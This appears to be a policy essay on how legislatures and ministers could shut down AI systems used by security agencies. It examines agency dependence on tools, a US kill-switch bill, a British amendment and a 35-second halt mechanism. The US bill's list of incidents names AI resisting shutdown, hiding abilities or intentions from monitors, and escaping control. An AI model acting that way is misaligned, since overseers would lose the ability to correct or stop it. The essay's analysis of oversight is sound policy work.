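The Pentagon replaced one product with others that do the same work, so nobody had to give up an activity. Michael concluded that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" and that the department should keep several. That is sensible for a buyer and makes a supplier easier to drop, but it does not help a legislature that wants an agency to stop using AI for a particular purpose. An order that named one product would barely affect an agency with four suppliers, because the activity would continue with the other three.

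Ending an activity is technically simpler than replacing a product, because no new model has to pass security review, but it leaves work undone. Suppose a translation tool reads 100,000 intercepted messages a day, and the agency has kept enough linguists to read 2,000. If the tool is shut down, 98 per cent of the messages will go unread the next day. The agency cannot quickly rehire the linguists it let go, and if an attack follows, the public will know which legislators voted for the shutdown.

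Legislators who leave a harmful tool running take a much smaller political risk than those who shut it down, since the people it harms may never find out. A power to stop the tool can therefore exist in law for years without anyone being willing to use it. The agency can keep the tool running without defying or deceiving anyone, just by describing accurately what would happen if it were shut down.

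Judges respond to the same pressure. Germany's constitutional court let Hesse's police keep using an unconstitutional provision for a time because their work might depend on it. In April the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere with the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. In that case the Pentagon wanted to remove a model, but the same reasoning would count against forcing it to remove one it wanted to keep.

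An agency's dependence on a tool is poor evidence that the tool works well, although agencies can fairly reply that they depend on it because it is useful, and that voters may want them to have useful tools. Dependence shows how much work an agency has handed to software. An agency that has lost its linguists, for example, will depend heavily on translation software even if the translations are bad.

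Dependence also builds up without any decision that someone would think to report. Staff first use a tool to check their own work, then check the tool's work, and later move to other jobs. After Trump's order, the US health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, an organisation would finish this work before it needs to stop using a system.

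Legislators can make a system easier to shut down if they plan for it before funding the system. They could require a written plan for working without it, including who would do the work, how long the change would take and what would go undone. The agency could then work without the system for a day every few months and report what happened. Keeping this ability means paying some people for work that software could do more cheaply, and a finance ministry will object. The expense is easiest to justify for systems that affect people's rights, because a court or legislature is most likely to stop those.

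### The American kill-switch bill

Two legislators proposed laws in 2026 to ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous AI system. The US proposal, by Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026). Under its 13 July text, the secretary of homeland security would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down.

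The secretary could order a company to use these abilities after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

1. an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
2. it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
3. it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. it escapes control, for instance by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

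Incidents during structured testing would not count. A company that received an order would have to warn its users where practicable, preserve the weights and confirm that it had obeyed. If it did not, it could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit.

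Some of these shutdown arrangements are better than those for stopping an intelligence programme. The secretary would have to verify each shutdown through an audit, an inspection or another technical check, rather than rely on the company's word. The secretary would also have to consider intermediate steps, such as slowing a model down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. These steps would make stopping less disruptive.

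The bill gives Congress very little say in these orders. The secretary would report to Congress after giving an order, with no deadline for the report, and Congress would not vote on the order. Before giving the order, the secretary would consult the director of national intelligence, whose agencies might be using the model. The public could not use freedom of information law to obtain non-public information that companies submit.

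The bill also doesn't seem to cover an agency's own system. It covers a company only if the company operates the technology, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and, together with its affiliates, earns at least $500 million a year from it. The model must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. An agency that built the hypothetical ranking tool and ran it for its own analysts would not be selling anything. The secretary could revise these definitions every year and would have to consider national security when doing so, but using that power to cover intelligence agencies would require a cabinet member to choose to regulate the administration's own agencies.

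Even a wider definition of a covered incident would include only cases of AI behaving in ways people did not intend, and the ranking tool scores residents because the agency wants it to. Companies would have to be able to suspend an account that might break the law, but the secretary's emergency power begins only once a covered incident has occurred, so officials who misuse a model that follows their instructions would not trigger it.

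Lieu's draft bill also does not settle whether a company's duty to be able to stop its own technology covers copies of commercial models on classified systems. Anthropic would almost certainly be large enough for the duty to apply, but it has told two courts that it cannot stop a copy on the Pentagon's classified systems. If the duty includes those copies, Anthropic would have to build the remote switch that the Pentagon first accused it of having. Otherwise, the bill would no longer cover a model once a security agency took delivery of it.

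Unless both chambers pass this bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse, and Lieu or someone else will have to introduce it again.

### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause, NC12, for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of important computer networks. Under the clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), regulations could give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres use or deploy. Eleven other MPs supported it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

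The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in a computer network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Such a failure could include an attack that people carried out with AI, so the clause covers deliberate misuse that the American bill might not cover.

It would still leave out most of what a security agency does with its own software. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the organisations that provide essential services, can use it. A GCHQ tool for its own analysts would appear not to meet this definition. The power over whole data centres has the same limit, because the emergency must involve a system that meets the definition. If GCHQ used a commercial service that the public also used, a shutdown might cut off GCHQ as well,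 but only as a side effect.

Sobel's clause protects intelligence work by counting a serious loss of Britain's "intelligence capabilities" among the catastrophic risks that would justify a shutdown. A minister could therefore turn off a commercial AI system that endangered GCHQ. The clause would give the minister no new power over an AI system if GCHQ's own use of it endangered the public.

Parliament would have a larger role than Congress would under Lieu's bill. The minister would have to lay a report before Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. This is an improvement because opposition members could question the minister while the shutdown was still news. But the debate would come after the order, and the clause doesn't require a vote to confirm or cancel it. The High Court could cancel some of the minister's enforcement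 steps or award compensation if a data centre's operator applied.

Sobel paid more attention than Lieu to whether a shutdown would work in practice. Sobel's clause would require data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they could resume. As of 3 June 2026, the Commons had not considered the clause.

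Speed is a good reason to give a minister an emergency switch. A minister can act within the hour, but a legislature cannot meet, hear evidence and vote while an AI system is breaking into hospitals' computers. This argument applies only to the first few days, so it does not justify denying elected members a say in whether a shutdown continues, or the power to start one when they object to a system the minister accepts.

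A law meant to control security agencies would need a different trigger, such as a watchdog's finding that a system had operated unlawfully or beyond its authorisation. The watchdog could suspend the system briefly, and the minister would have to justify any restart to the intelligence committee. These shutdowns would need someone outside the agency who could order them, which neither proposal provides. Most would not be urgent enough to need special equipment.

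### A halt in 35 seconds

OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, but that was a very different task. OpenAI was describing a pause that leaves the model in place, on systems it runs itself, using a mechanism it had built in advance. The Pentagon had to remove a product from software that several organisations had built around it, and had to do so during a war without interrupting the work.

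An agency controls the computers on its own network about as fully as OpenAI controls its own, so it could build a similar halt for its AI systems. A legislature could make this a condition of funding them. The inspector-general could then test the halt by ordering it without warning, timing the response and checking the logs for any system that kept producing results. The test would also show which other work stopped when the model did, giving the legislature a realistic estimate of how much a permanent shutdown would disrupt the agency.

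A fast halt mainly helps with agents, which can do a lot of damage in an hour. For the ranking tool, stopping tonight's run matters less than dealing with the scores it produced on all the earlier nights. An exercise also tests only the systems on the agency's list, so an inspector who watches forty models stop in 35 seconds still doesn't know whether an unlisted model could be stopped.
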